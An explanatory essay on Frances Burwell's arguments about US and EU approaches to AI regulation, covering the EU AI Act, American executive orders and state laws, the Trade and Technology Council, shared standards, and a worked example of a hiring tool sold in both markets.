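# Frances Burwell on US and EU approaches to AI and the prospects for cooperation

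## Burwell's work and the two ways of regulating AI

Frances G. Burwell is a distinguished fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and writes about US-EU relations, especially digital policy. She has argued that the two sides wanted much the same things from artificial intelligence policy but used different means, with the EU passing a binding law and Washington relying on company promises, presidential orders and older laws. In *Looking ahead to the next chapter of US-EU digital collaboration*, Burwell (2024) credited regular talks between officials with drawing the two sides together and looked to more such talks for further cooperation. Politics after 2024 undercut that hope, as she had warned it might if Donald Trump won the election. In *The art of the transatlantic deal*, Burwell (2025) advised the EU to stop depending on a strategic partnership and seek a series of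 deals instead.

Burwell has spent much of her career at the Atlantic Council. She was its vice president for European Union and Special Initiatives until January 2017, and her biography there says she directs its Transatlantic Digital Marketplace Initiative, which the Council set up in 2015 to improve cooperation between the US and the EU on digital matters. She also works for McLarty Associates, a Washington consultancy. The Council's biography gives her title at the firm as senior director, while the firm's own page, McLarty Associates' *Frances G. Burwell*, lists her as managing director and head of research, advising clients on the EU and US-EU relations. She is also on the advisory board of Allied for Startups, a network that lobbies for young technology companies. She therefore advises paying clients on the subject she analyses for the think tank, which is relevant to her warnings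 about burdens on business. Her texts do not argue against European regulation as such, though. In *Digital sovereignty* (2026), she and Kenneth Propp, a former legal counselor at the US Mission to the EU, accept that Europe may set whatever rules it likes for its own market.

### The argument before AI

Burwell had argued for years that the United States should engage early with EU digital policy before she extended the argument to AI. In *Making America First in the Digital Economy* (2018), she called the EU a "regulatory superpower" and a major market for American companies. It accounted for almost half of US digital trade, with a US surplus of $71 billion in 2015. She reasoned that early engagement might moderate European policy, and that without it, Europe's heavily regulated approach would probably become the global norm, or China and Russia would set the terms. She made the case again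 to the incoming Biden administration in the Atlantic Council's *Engaging Europe* (2020). US exports to the EU of information technology services, and of services that could be delivered over a network whether or not they were, had reached $188 billion in 2018, ten times the figure for China. She warned that the EU "often becomes rigid in its policy approach" once it has an internal consensus, so American officials would have to work hard to influence laws already proposed. She recommended a US-EU Digital Council of senior officials, meeting every six months, and a dialogue on AI that might cover common security standards and rules on transferring technology.

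Her argument relies on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe because companies find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. Burwell described the mechanism in 2018 without using the name, observing that the big technology firms often found it easier to adopt the EU's rules everywhere than to run different practices in each region. They were motivated by the "predictability and size of the market" much more than by liking the rules. By 2020 she could point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which many American companies had applied to their whole global business. EU negotiators also promote the approach directly by writing it into trade agreements.

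The EU's AI rules may not spread abroad as well as its privacy rules. *Experts react* collected comments by Burwell, Brookie and colleagues in December 2023, just after negotiators had settled the AI Act. In it, Burwell's Council colleague Nicole Lawler thought the law could add to the Brussels effect, but feared that weak enforcement would diminish it. Years after the GDPR took effect, millions of small and medium-sized European firms reportedly still did not comply.

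### How the AI Act works

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The law firm Cooley notes that it covers companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. The Act divides most duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. Their duties depend mainly on how the system is used. *A Deal on the EU's AI Act*, published by the German Marshall Fund think tank when negotiations ended, points out that most uses face no restriction.

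The Act bans a short list of uses outright, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and software that infers employees' emotions at work. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

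The Act allows high-risk systems but subjects them to the heaviest duties. It identifies them by the field in which they are used. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists education, employment, critical infrastructure, public services, law enforcement and border control. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law can also count as high-risk. Providers have to manage risks, govern their data and document what they have built. In her entry in *Experts react*, Burwell stressed that this gives the people affected transparency and a way to appeal.

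Transparency duties are lighter but apply to more systems. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output as artificial. The marking duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, and Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for older ones.

General-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are hard to regulate by use because the developer cannot know everything customers will do with them. The Act has separate rules for these models, which require developers to document them and pass information to the companies that build on them. For models that pose systemic risks, Fortune (2023) listed "adversarial testing", in which testers try to make the model misbehave, along with rules on cybersecurity and energy efficiency. Burwell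 described this part of the law imprecisely in 2024, when she wrote that negotiators had added provisions to ensure that generative AI "was treated as high risk". Under the adopted text, a generative system is high-risk only if it falls into one of the sensitive categories, as a chatbot that screened job applicants would.

A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €35 million if that is more. For most other breaches the maximum is 3 percent or €15 million. National authorities police most systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the amendments of July 2026, which expanded the office's enforcement role. Burwell wrote in December 2023 that the Biden administration had similar aspirations to the EU's, but that Brussels had "real rules, backed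 up with serious potential fines".

### Where American rules get their force

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. It relies on sector-based regulation, in which existing agencies apply the laws of their own fields to AI, and on steps a president can take without Congress. How far these measures bind companies depends on their legal authority.

A voluntary commitment on AI safety is a public promise that a company makes to the government, and no law enforces it. A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter rules later. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Advances AI Governance with New Safety Guidelines*, fifteen companies had made such commitments before President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and Apple joined them afterwards.

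An executive order has legal force mainly over the government itself. The president instructs federal agencies, and this affects companies when an agency changes its purchasing terms or uses a power that Congress has already granted. Biden's order gave agencies tasks with deadlines. On 24 October 2024 the White House announced that they had finished every action due in the first year, as the law firm Mintz reported in *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order* (2024). Burwell described the order as imposing rules on companies that wanted AI-related business with the US government. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025.

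An agency acting under existing law has firmer legal authority because it enforces an act of Congress and can go to court. But it can act on AI only where the statute already covers the conduct, and it usually acts after the harm is done. State laws also bind companies, but only within the state's borders. Burwell expected Congress to struggle with a comprehensive AI law and noted in 2024 that some states had begun to pass their own.

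### One hiring tool, two markets

Suppose an American company builds a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, then sells it to employers in Munich and Columbus, Ohio.

In Germany the tool is a high-risk system, because the Act's list of employment uses includes recruitment. Most of the duties fall on the seller and must be met before the sale. They apply from 2 December 2027, after EU lawmakers postponed them. The seller must identify how the tool could harm applicants and reduce those risks. It must also examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the tool so that a recruiter can overrule it. Technical standards, which are agreed specifications for testing and documenting a product, can help the seller show that it has met these requirements. The seller assesses the tool itself, without needing an official's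 approval in advance. It then signs a declaration that the tool conforms, adds the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and enters the tool in an EU database.

The Munich employer must follow the seller's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the ranking's role in the decision. If the tool proves defective, the seller must fix or withdraw it, and the authorities can order it off the market. Either company can be fined, up to the 3 percent ceiling.

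Until December 2027, regulation of the Munich sale looks much closer to the American approach. The employer is mainly subject to general laws, the GDPR and Germany's equal-treatment act, and an applicant who suspects bias has to complain afterward. But the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work already applies in full, and the Commission reads it as covering recruitment. The tool would fall under that ban if it also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews.

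In Ohio, the seller can market the tool without filing anything with a federal authority. The voluntary commitments do not help the applicant because they mostly concern the safety of advanced models, and an executive order on AI would matter chiefly if the buyer were a federal agency. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does apply. It forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, whether a manager or a program does the sorting. It does not require the employer to disclose the ranking, so a rejected candidate may never learn of it. A candidate who suspects bias can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, and either the agency or the candidate may later sue. If the tool screened out women at a markedly higher rate than men, the employer would have to show that the ranking measures something the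 job requires. An employer that loses may have to provide back pay and change its practice.

The American outcome is harder to predict for two reasons. First, Title VII covers employers, unions and employment agencies, so it is unclear when companies that sell hiring software are liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a discrimination suit against a software vendor proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using its screening tools. Second, enforcement depends on the administration. In April 2025, Trump directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent, the kind a biased ranking tool is most likely to produce. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

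State law can bring American rules closer to those that apply in Germany. Burwell singled out Colorado's May 2024 law, which she thought placed restrictions and responsibilities on AI developers similar to those in the AI Act. The two laws do treat hiring tools similarly. Under the Colorado law as passed that month, the seller must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and document the tool's known limits for the employer. The employer must assess the tool's impact, notify applicants, and give those it rejects reasons and a chance to appeal. The state's attorney general enforces the law. But the seller doesn't have to make a declaration of conformity before the sale, as the AI Act requires, and the penalties are much smaller than the Act's, which can be a percentage of worldwide turnover.

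The seller still has to decide whether to maintain one version of the tool or two. Some of what the AI Act requires is paperwork for the European sale, such as the declaration and the database entry, which the Ohio customer never has to see. But once engineers have cleaned up the training data and added an override for Munich, removing those changes for Ohio would cost money and gain the seller nothing, especially since a less biased ranking also lowers the risk of a Title VII suit. If the Brussels effect works for hiring tools, it will probably spread the Act's engineering requirements further than its procedures.

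## The AI Act and US policy: her case that the two sides were converging

Burwell made her case in three short texts between June 2023 and October 2024. In that time the AI Act went from a parliamentary draft to a law in force, and the Biden administration went from collecting promises from companies to issuing an executive order. She began by describing the purpose of the European law and ended by arguing that Washington had largely come to share the European view.

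### Her three statements

On 15 June 2023, the day after the European Parliament voted for its draft of the Act, Burwell commented on it in the Atlantic Council's *The world’s regulatory superpower is taking on a regulatory nightmare*. She called it "above all" a law about transparency and redress. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and they should be able to appeal its decisions to a human. One of her examples was a biased system in the Netherlands that had wrongly marked thousands of people as welfare cheats. She also expected the Act to separate democracies from states that use technology "to control their publics", because it limits what governments may do with AI.

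The adopted Act does more for transparency than for redress. It lets people demand an explanation, but the right to have a human step in comes from the older GDPR. In *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* (2023), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, cites the example of Uber, which had to reinstate six drivers under the GDPR in 2021 because an algorithm alone had fired them.

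By December 2023 negotiators had settled the Act's text. Commenting with colleagues that month, Burwell wrote that governments would now "move beyond codes of conduct and voluntary guidelines". Although she emphasized Brussels's "real rules", she thought the EU and the US were "headed in the same direction". She found the same aspirations in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that the White House had issued in October 2022.

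Burwell made her strongest claim of convergence in an October 2024 essay. She wrote that the Biden administration had moved from inaction to voluntary guidelines and then to Executive Order 14110, and had "largely adopted the EU's risk-based approach to AI". She gave part of the credit to the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for US and EU ministers and officials. She said the administration had adopted the approach "at least in its assessment of the dangers and its objectives". Her claim therefore covers what the two governments wanted, but leaves open whether companies had to do the same things on both sides of the Atlantic.

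### Shared aims, different duties

The evidence supports her on aims. Engler compared the draft Act with the AI Bill of Rights and a voluntary risk-management framework from the US standards agency, NIST, and found "near perfect overlap" in their principles, which included safety, non-discrimination and privacy. Public opinion may not differ much either. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026) summarises a survey by the political scientist Andreas Jungherr's institute, which covered 9,000 people in nine countries. Germans and Americans gave broadly similar answers about AI in policing and the military.

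It is less certain that Washington "adopted" the approach from Europe. In November 2020, under the first Trump administration, the White House budget office told agencies to match their regulation of AI to the harm a failure could cause. The Commission proposed the AI Act five months later.

Engler saw "far more areas of divergence than convergence" on duties, and he thought the causes were structural. The EU could write binding rules for a list of uses, while American agencies were limited to existing statutes, and none could enforce, in any sector, all the principles that the White House had endorsed. Many agencies had not even worked out what they could do. A 2019 executive order required them to plan how they would regulate AI, but by December 2022 only five of 41 major agencies had produced a plan. Engler was writing before Biden's order, the strongest American measure, but that order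 could not give agencies new statutory powers, which only Congress can grant.

Two of Burwell's Atlantic Council colleagues raised the same problem alongside her in December 2023. Graham Brookie thought Biden's order gave industry fairly concrete guidance but "sorely needs a legislative companion". Rose Jackson doubted that the United States could engage meaningfully until it passed a federal privacy law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had been enacted by May 2025, and none of those created broad powers to regulate AI.

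Her colleagues also disagreed about how well the Act protects people from the state. Konstantinos Komaitis noted that the December 2023 deal banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but could still let the police use it, and that member states kept a further exemption for national security. He feared that governments would use these gaps for mass surveillance. Kenneth Propp was less worried. He saw the deal as an ordinary EU compromise that let police identify people remotely in public spaces, for instance by live facial recognition, only for listed purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. He added that few American localities restricted this kind of policing and that federal action was not realistic. If a democratic AI policy is judged by its limits on the police, the Act set Europe apart from the United States as well as from China.

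### One model, two thresholds

Even when the two sides were closest, their duties for the largest models were far apart. Both used the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), as a rough sign of how capable, and so how risky, a model might be. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, a comparison from spring 2024, reports that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Biden's order required reports on models above 10²⁶, ten times as many.

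A model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations is at five times the European threshold and half the American one. In the EU, its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous, but it has to make that argument to the regulator. Under Biden's order, the same developer did not have to report anything unless it had trained the model mainly on biological sequence data, for which the threshold was much lower.

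Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. The commitments included testing models before release.

If the developer had used slightly more than twice the computing power, the American order would have required it to tell the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests, but not to fix any problems the tests found. The order concentrated on national security, including biological and nuclear weapons, while the Act's concept of systemic risk also covers major accidents and large-scale discrimination. In spring 2024 Brookings knew of no model above the American threshold, though OpenAI and Google probably had models above the European one.

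Burwell describes generative AI as high risk, which mixes up these rules with the separate ones for high-risk systems. She was also only partly right that lawmakers "hastily added" provisions after ChatGPT took off. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had already included general-purpose AI in the position it adopted in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Lawmakers did add the rules for the models themselves in 2023.

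Burwell described Biden's order as imposing rules on companies that wanted AI-related business with the government, but she did not mention its reporting duty, which would have strengthened her case. The order did lead to new terms for federal purchasing, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to government. But the reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national security. It covered any developer above the threshold, whether or not it sold anything to the government, so the United States briefly had a binding rule for those few companies.

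### Washington goes back to promises

The rule lasted until Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as Burwell had warned he would. Six months later he signed three more orders alongside an AI Action Plan. Burwell's description of Biden's order better fits one of these, which, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, allows agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality.

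In December 2025 Trump issued a new order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. A president cannot strike down a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on judges, Congress and how much a state needs the money. The larger states have not backed down. By June 2026 California required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information, and New York's law added incident reporting. Illinois had passed the country's first requirement for independent safety audits, the GW Regulatory Studies Center reports.

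Colorado, Burwell's example of a state following the EU, did retreat. Its 2024 law was the first in the country to place broad obligations on developers and users of high-risk AI, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. The law faced months of federal opposition and a lawsuit, and on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The new statute drops the term "high-risk" and covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

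The changes remove much of what made the law look European. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessment among the requirements dropped. A Denver employer with a hiring tool, for example, would no longer have to assess it for bias every year. Companies must still disclose their use of such tools and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The remaining requirements are closer to the transparency that Burwell had praised in the European draft than to the "restrictions and responsibilities" she saw in the original Colorado law. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

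The federal government, meanwhile, grew more interested in the most capable models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to let officials vet powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the cut to industry pushback. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. PPC Land considers the order's logic "structurally identical" to that of Biden's safety review, since in both cases the government wants to see powerful models before the public does. But Biden's order legally required developers to hand over information, while Trump's lets officials examine the model itself if its developer agrees. OpenAI agreed for its Astra model. Its chief executive,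 Sam Altman, called the process voluntary and added, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders will find it hard to judge what the review involves.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

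The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month. By then they must also announce how they will introduce technical controls, which are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. These promises are more specific than those of 2023, and an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

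Burwell predicted in December 2023 that governments would move beyond voluntary guidelines. The US government has not done so yet, but it still may. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. After the Democrats won Congress in November 2026, Echikson and Bologa's *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (2026) suggested that Europeans who want more tech regulation might find partners there.

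### Brussels delays some rules and enforces others

The EU also still uses voluntary codes. The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice that spells out how to meet them. It was published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is optional, as it was for the American commitments, but Meta must still comply with the Act and show the regulator in some other way that it does.

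Burwell wrote in October 2024 that there were "few indications of any back-tracking" on the EU's new digital laws. That was a fair reading at the time, and she said that much would depend on Europe's debate about competitiveness. Thirteen months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The rules for systems used in fields such as hiring moved back sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products a year, to August 2028.

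The Commission blamed the delay partly on member states that had not prepared. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 had fully designated the authorities that would oversee the Act, according to the news site Forkast. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch was not persuaded. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), he warned that someone could lose a loan because of a biased model and never know it. A critic writing in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) instead thought the Act overregulated high-risk systems and found the changes "more cosmetic than real".

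Whether this counts as back-tracking depends on what happens in December 2027. Lawmakers kept the main duties and added a ban on certain sexual deepfakes, but they postponed the protections for people subject to machine decisions, which Burwell had treated as central to the Act. The delay has also produced an odd sort of convergence, since in December 2026 neither the European rules for hiring tools nor Colorado's are in effect. If both timetables hold, Colorado's weaker rules will take effect eleven months before Europe's.

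For general-purpose models, the EU has moved in the opposite direction. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, order evaluations of their models, require corrections and impose fines. It used the first of these powers on 1 September, when it sent questions to more than 30 AI providers. Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can now compel the developer of the 5×10²⁵ model to answer its questions, whereas the developer's cooperation with the US government is voluntary.

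### Virkkunen's argument from courts and states

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, nevertheless told Axios in September 2026 that "the differences are not so big when we look at it in practice." She was speaking around the time of a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had just urged governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. She said Europe regulates in advance while Americans often reach similar safeguards through court cases, and US states already have hundreds of rules of their own.

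Burwell had looked to the White House for convergence, while Virkkunen made the same argument about American actors the White House does not control. Some evidence supports Virkkunen's view. In August 2026 Meta settled with 51 attorneys general and agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. *US Courts Emerge as Tech’s Sheriff* (Echikson, 2026) describes American action on app stores and online advertising, which European regulators also welcomed. Mark Scott, who like Burwell is a fellow at the Atlantic Council, wrote in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) that the two sides were gradually moving closer on AI governance even as they lost trust in each other.

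Yet Virkkunen's best examples are about social media and competition. The Meta settlement binds one company and came after the alleged harm, so it is little guide to whether a court would ever make a developer test a model before releasing it. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are better evidence because they deal with advanced AI directly and apply before harm occurs, but Trump's December 2025 order was meant to stop laws of this kind. Virkkunen also had a reason to play down the differences, since her hosts were presenting European regulation as the example to avoid.

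The two sides may now be closest on testing before release. Virkkunen told Axios that the EU was drawing up its own framework for such testing and that she was discussing the subject with the other G7 members.

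## The Trade and Technology Council, the G7 and the AI summits

Burwell wanted American and European officials to discuss such questions regularly in their own forum. She designed one in 2021, but the US and EU set up a different body, the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). She assessed the TTC in 2022 and 2023, and in 2024 urged them to revamp or replace it.

### Her plan for a Digital Council

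Burwell's *Proposal for a US-EU Digital Council* (2021) argued for a broader body than the TTC, which the EU had already proposed. The TTC's planned agenda left out data transfers, online platforms and digital taxes. Her council would take all of these together, so that ministers could trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. On AI, it could settle the outline of the US-EU accord the EU had suggested and leave specialists to negotiate the text.

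She wanted Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, to lead the European side, joined by commissioners such as Valdis Dombrovskis and Thierry Breton. The American side was harder to fill because so many departments and independent agencies shared authority over technology. She suggested Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai, plus someone from the White House who could make other agencies follow through. Legislators, companies and consumer groups would meet the ministers alongside the main sessions. In 2020 she had wanted a meeting every six months, but she now thought ministers were unlikely to meet more than once a year.

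Burwell did not expect the council to make decisions. Several earlier US-EU dialogues had gone dormant, but the EU-US Energy Council had survived, and she used it as her model. It had given ministers a place to discuss gas exports and energy security, though it had not resolved the dispute over climate change under Trump. She called agreement on every issue "an impossible ambition" and conceded that more talks might uncover more differences. The Atlantic Council's Europe Center published the proposal and thanked Google in it for supporting the center's work. Google had an obvious interest in early American influence on EU law.

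A month later the US and the EU launched the TTC. Its five co-chairs, Blinken, Raimondo, Tai, Vestager and Dombrovskis, were all on Burwell's list. But they split the work among ten working groups, and she had warned against dividing digital policy into compartments.

### Two assessments and a last appeal

By the end of 2022 the TTC had met three times at ministerial level. In *Chasing Transatlantic Alignment on Digital Issues*, Burwell (2022) compared the existing bodies rather than proposing a new one. Everyday diplomacy followed no sustained plan. Specialised dialogues, such as the one between the Commission's competition department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, had mostly swapped information. The TTC should have done best because it had the most senior members, yet the two sides had moved closer mainly on matters that had little effect on domestic rules. AI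 was more promising, since American statements on it, once scarce, had sounded very similar to European ones for six months. Burwell doubted that a forum built on shared principles could harmonise regulation, and asked whether the finished AI Act would even be consistent with what the TTC had agreed.

Four months later she and Andrea G. Rodríguez, an analyst at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, described the problem as a dilemma in *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council* (Rodríguez and Burwell, 2023). They wrote that the TTC was best suited to issues that required no change in domestic law, but companies and other interested groups wanted it to deal with the issues that did. Some of those groups, including Boeing and the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, helped pay for the project behind the paper.

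They proposed keeping the same ministers in charge and giving them more to do. Task forces on major disputes, such as the one over American green subsidies, would report to the TTC's co-chairs. The TTC would take up cybersecurity and one or two ambitious new subjects, perhaps the metaverse or low-orbit satellites, and bring its results to wider bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They saw AI as the test case and expected the TTC to weaken if the final AI Act left little room for cooperation. They also recognized that the 2024 US election might reduce political support for the TTC, and thought it would then need business to defend it. They concluded that agreement on values was not enough "if regulatory autonomy is absolute".

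In October 2024 Burwell asked the next administration for "a revamped TTC or similar mechanism". She listed its subjects, from quantum computing to disinformation, but did not name its members. She left out competition policy because each side handles it through its own legal process. She also thought cooperation would become harder if Europe reserved parts of its market for European companies. The TTC's ministers had held their last meeting that April in Leuven, Belgium, and by 2025 she no longer expected the body to return.

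### The Joint Roadmap

The TTC's main product on AI was the Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management, which ministers issued in December 2022 at College Park, Maryland. It planned work on shared definitions, technical standards, and present and emerging risks.

Officials started with definitions and had agreed on 65 terms by November 2023, according to Andrijanič and Lawler (2023), in *Dispatch from Bletchley Park*. A second edition of the glossary followed in 2024. Shared definitions matter because two laboratories cannot compare their results if they mean different things by "bias" or "robustness".

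Rodríguez and Burwell feared that the Roadmap had come too late. The Council of the EU had adopted its position on the AI Act that same month, and they expected the Act to determine in practice what "risk" meant. The two sides ended up with very similar definitions anyway. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. NIST's voluntary framework of January 2023 uses almost the same formula, though it covers good consequences as well as bad. The important difference is that the Act attaches legal duties to a list of high-risk uses, while the NIST framework has no such list.

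One of the most useful shared definitions, that of an "AI system", came from the OECD rather than the TTC. The United States had helped to write it, and EU lawmakers based the Act's definition largely on it. This supports Rodríguez and Burwell's advice to work through wider bodies.

On standards, the Roadmap promised a shared collection of metrics and testing methods, as well as studies of existing standards. It praised cooperation in international standards bodies, but Rodríguez and Burwell pointed out that it committed neither government to anything. They still thought standards were especially promising, because the two sides agreed on how AI should be used even though they regulated it differently.

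### One test report under two legal systems

The hiring tool sold in Munich and Columbus shows how this could work. Suppose the seller tests it on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and it shortlists 300 men and 210 women. The women's selection rate is 70 percent of the men's. A common standard could specify how to draw the sample, calculate the ratio and record any correction. The seller would then write a single report with the data, method, result and any correction.

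In Europe, the report would go into the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. If the seller had followed a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities would have to presume that the tool meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In the United States, the same report would work for the parts of the NIST framework on measuring and managing risk. No federal law requires the seller to follow that framework, but the Ohio employer could demand the report in its contract and might use it in court if a rejected applicant sued.

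The ratio would still have different legal meanings in the US and the EU. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 80 percent as a sign of discrimination. The AI Act has no such figure, so a German authority would have to judge whether the seller had reduced the risk far enough. The seller would also still need the European declaration and CE mark, but it would save the cost of testing and documenting the tool twice.

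So far the European half of this arrangement is missing. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Copying international standards would not have solved the problem, because many of them treat risk as a threat to an organisation's goals, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Until the Commission cites a suitable standard, a seller can offer its NIST paperwork as evidence but gets no legal presumption of compliance from it.

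The American half lacks a legal duty. Colorado's 2024 law would have come close to creating one, because a company could have cited its use of the NIST framework as part of its defence, but the state has since replaced that law. The framework is also less settled than it was. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST is to remove its references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. A shared test for bias in hiring also needs people on both sides who are willing to work on fairness, but earlier in 2025 NIST told partner scientists to drop "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*.

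### Talking about the AI Act before the rules harden

In October 2024, Burwell proposed transatlantic conversations rather than joint standards. "As a first step", she wanted the two sides to discuss how the EU would implement the AI Act, because these discussions would determine how compatible their rules were in practice.

A standard describes how to test a high-risk tool, but it cannot settle whether the tool is high-risk. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as filing job applications by vacancy number, even in a listed field like employment, but never if they profile people. If the program also predicts which vacancy suits each applicant, the seller needs to know how regulators will read the exemption. American officials could raise such cases while the Commission was still drafting its guidance. The talks would not require changes to any law and could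 start long before engineers had finished a standard.

The weakness of the idea is that only the EU has a comprehensive law to discuss. American officials would be asking for lenient readings of European rules with little to offer in return. Burwell had seen in 2023 how hard it was to change EU rules once the Commission had proposed them, and implementation comes even later in the process.

One channel that might have served Burwell's purpose was a dialogue between the Commission's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. Both sides committed to it at the TTC's Leuven meeting, as Akin's *The EU and US Agree to Increase Cooperation* reports, and it began in Washington on 11 July 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). But the American institute tested models and studied risks and had no law to enforce, so it was better suited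 to discussing evaluation methods than how to interpret the AI Act.

It is also doubtful that regular talks would have prevented surprises. Rodríguez and Burwell credited the TTC with some convergence on export controls, but Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, find that coordination was limited even under Biden. His administration pressed the Netherlands to stop selling advanced chipmaking machines to China, over the objections of the Dutch manufacturer ASML. It then issued AI chip export rules that set stricter limits for Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states than for other EU members. Trump rescinded those rules, but the episode suggests that the TTC had little influence on American policy once national security was involved.

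### The Hiroshima process

The G7, which brings together seven large democracies and the EU, began the Hiroshima process on advanced AI in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. That October it issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. The code calls for companies to test their models before and after release, report what the models can and cannot do, protect them from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart note in *Global AI Governance* that the United States and the EU both endorsed the code.

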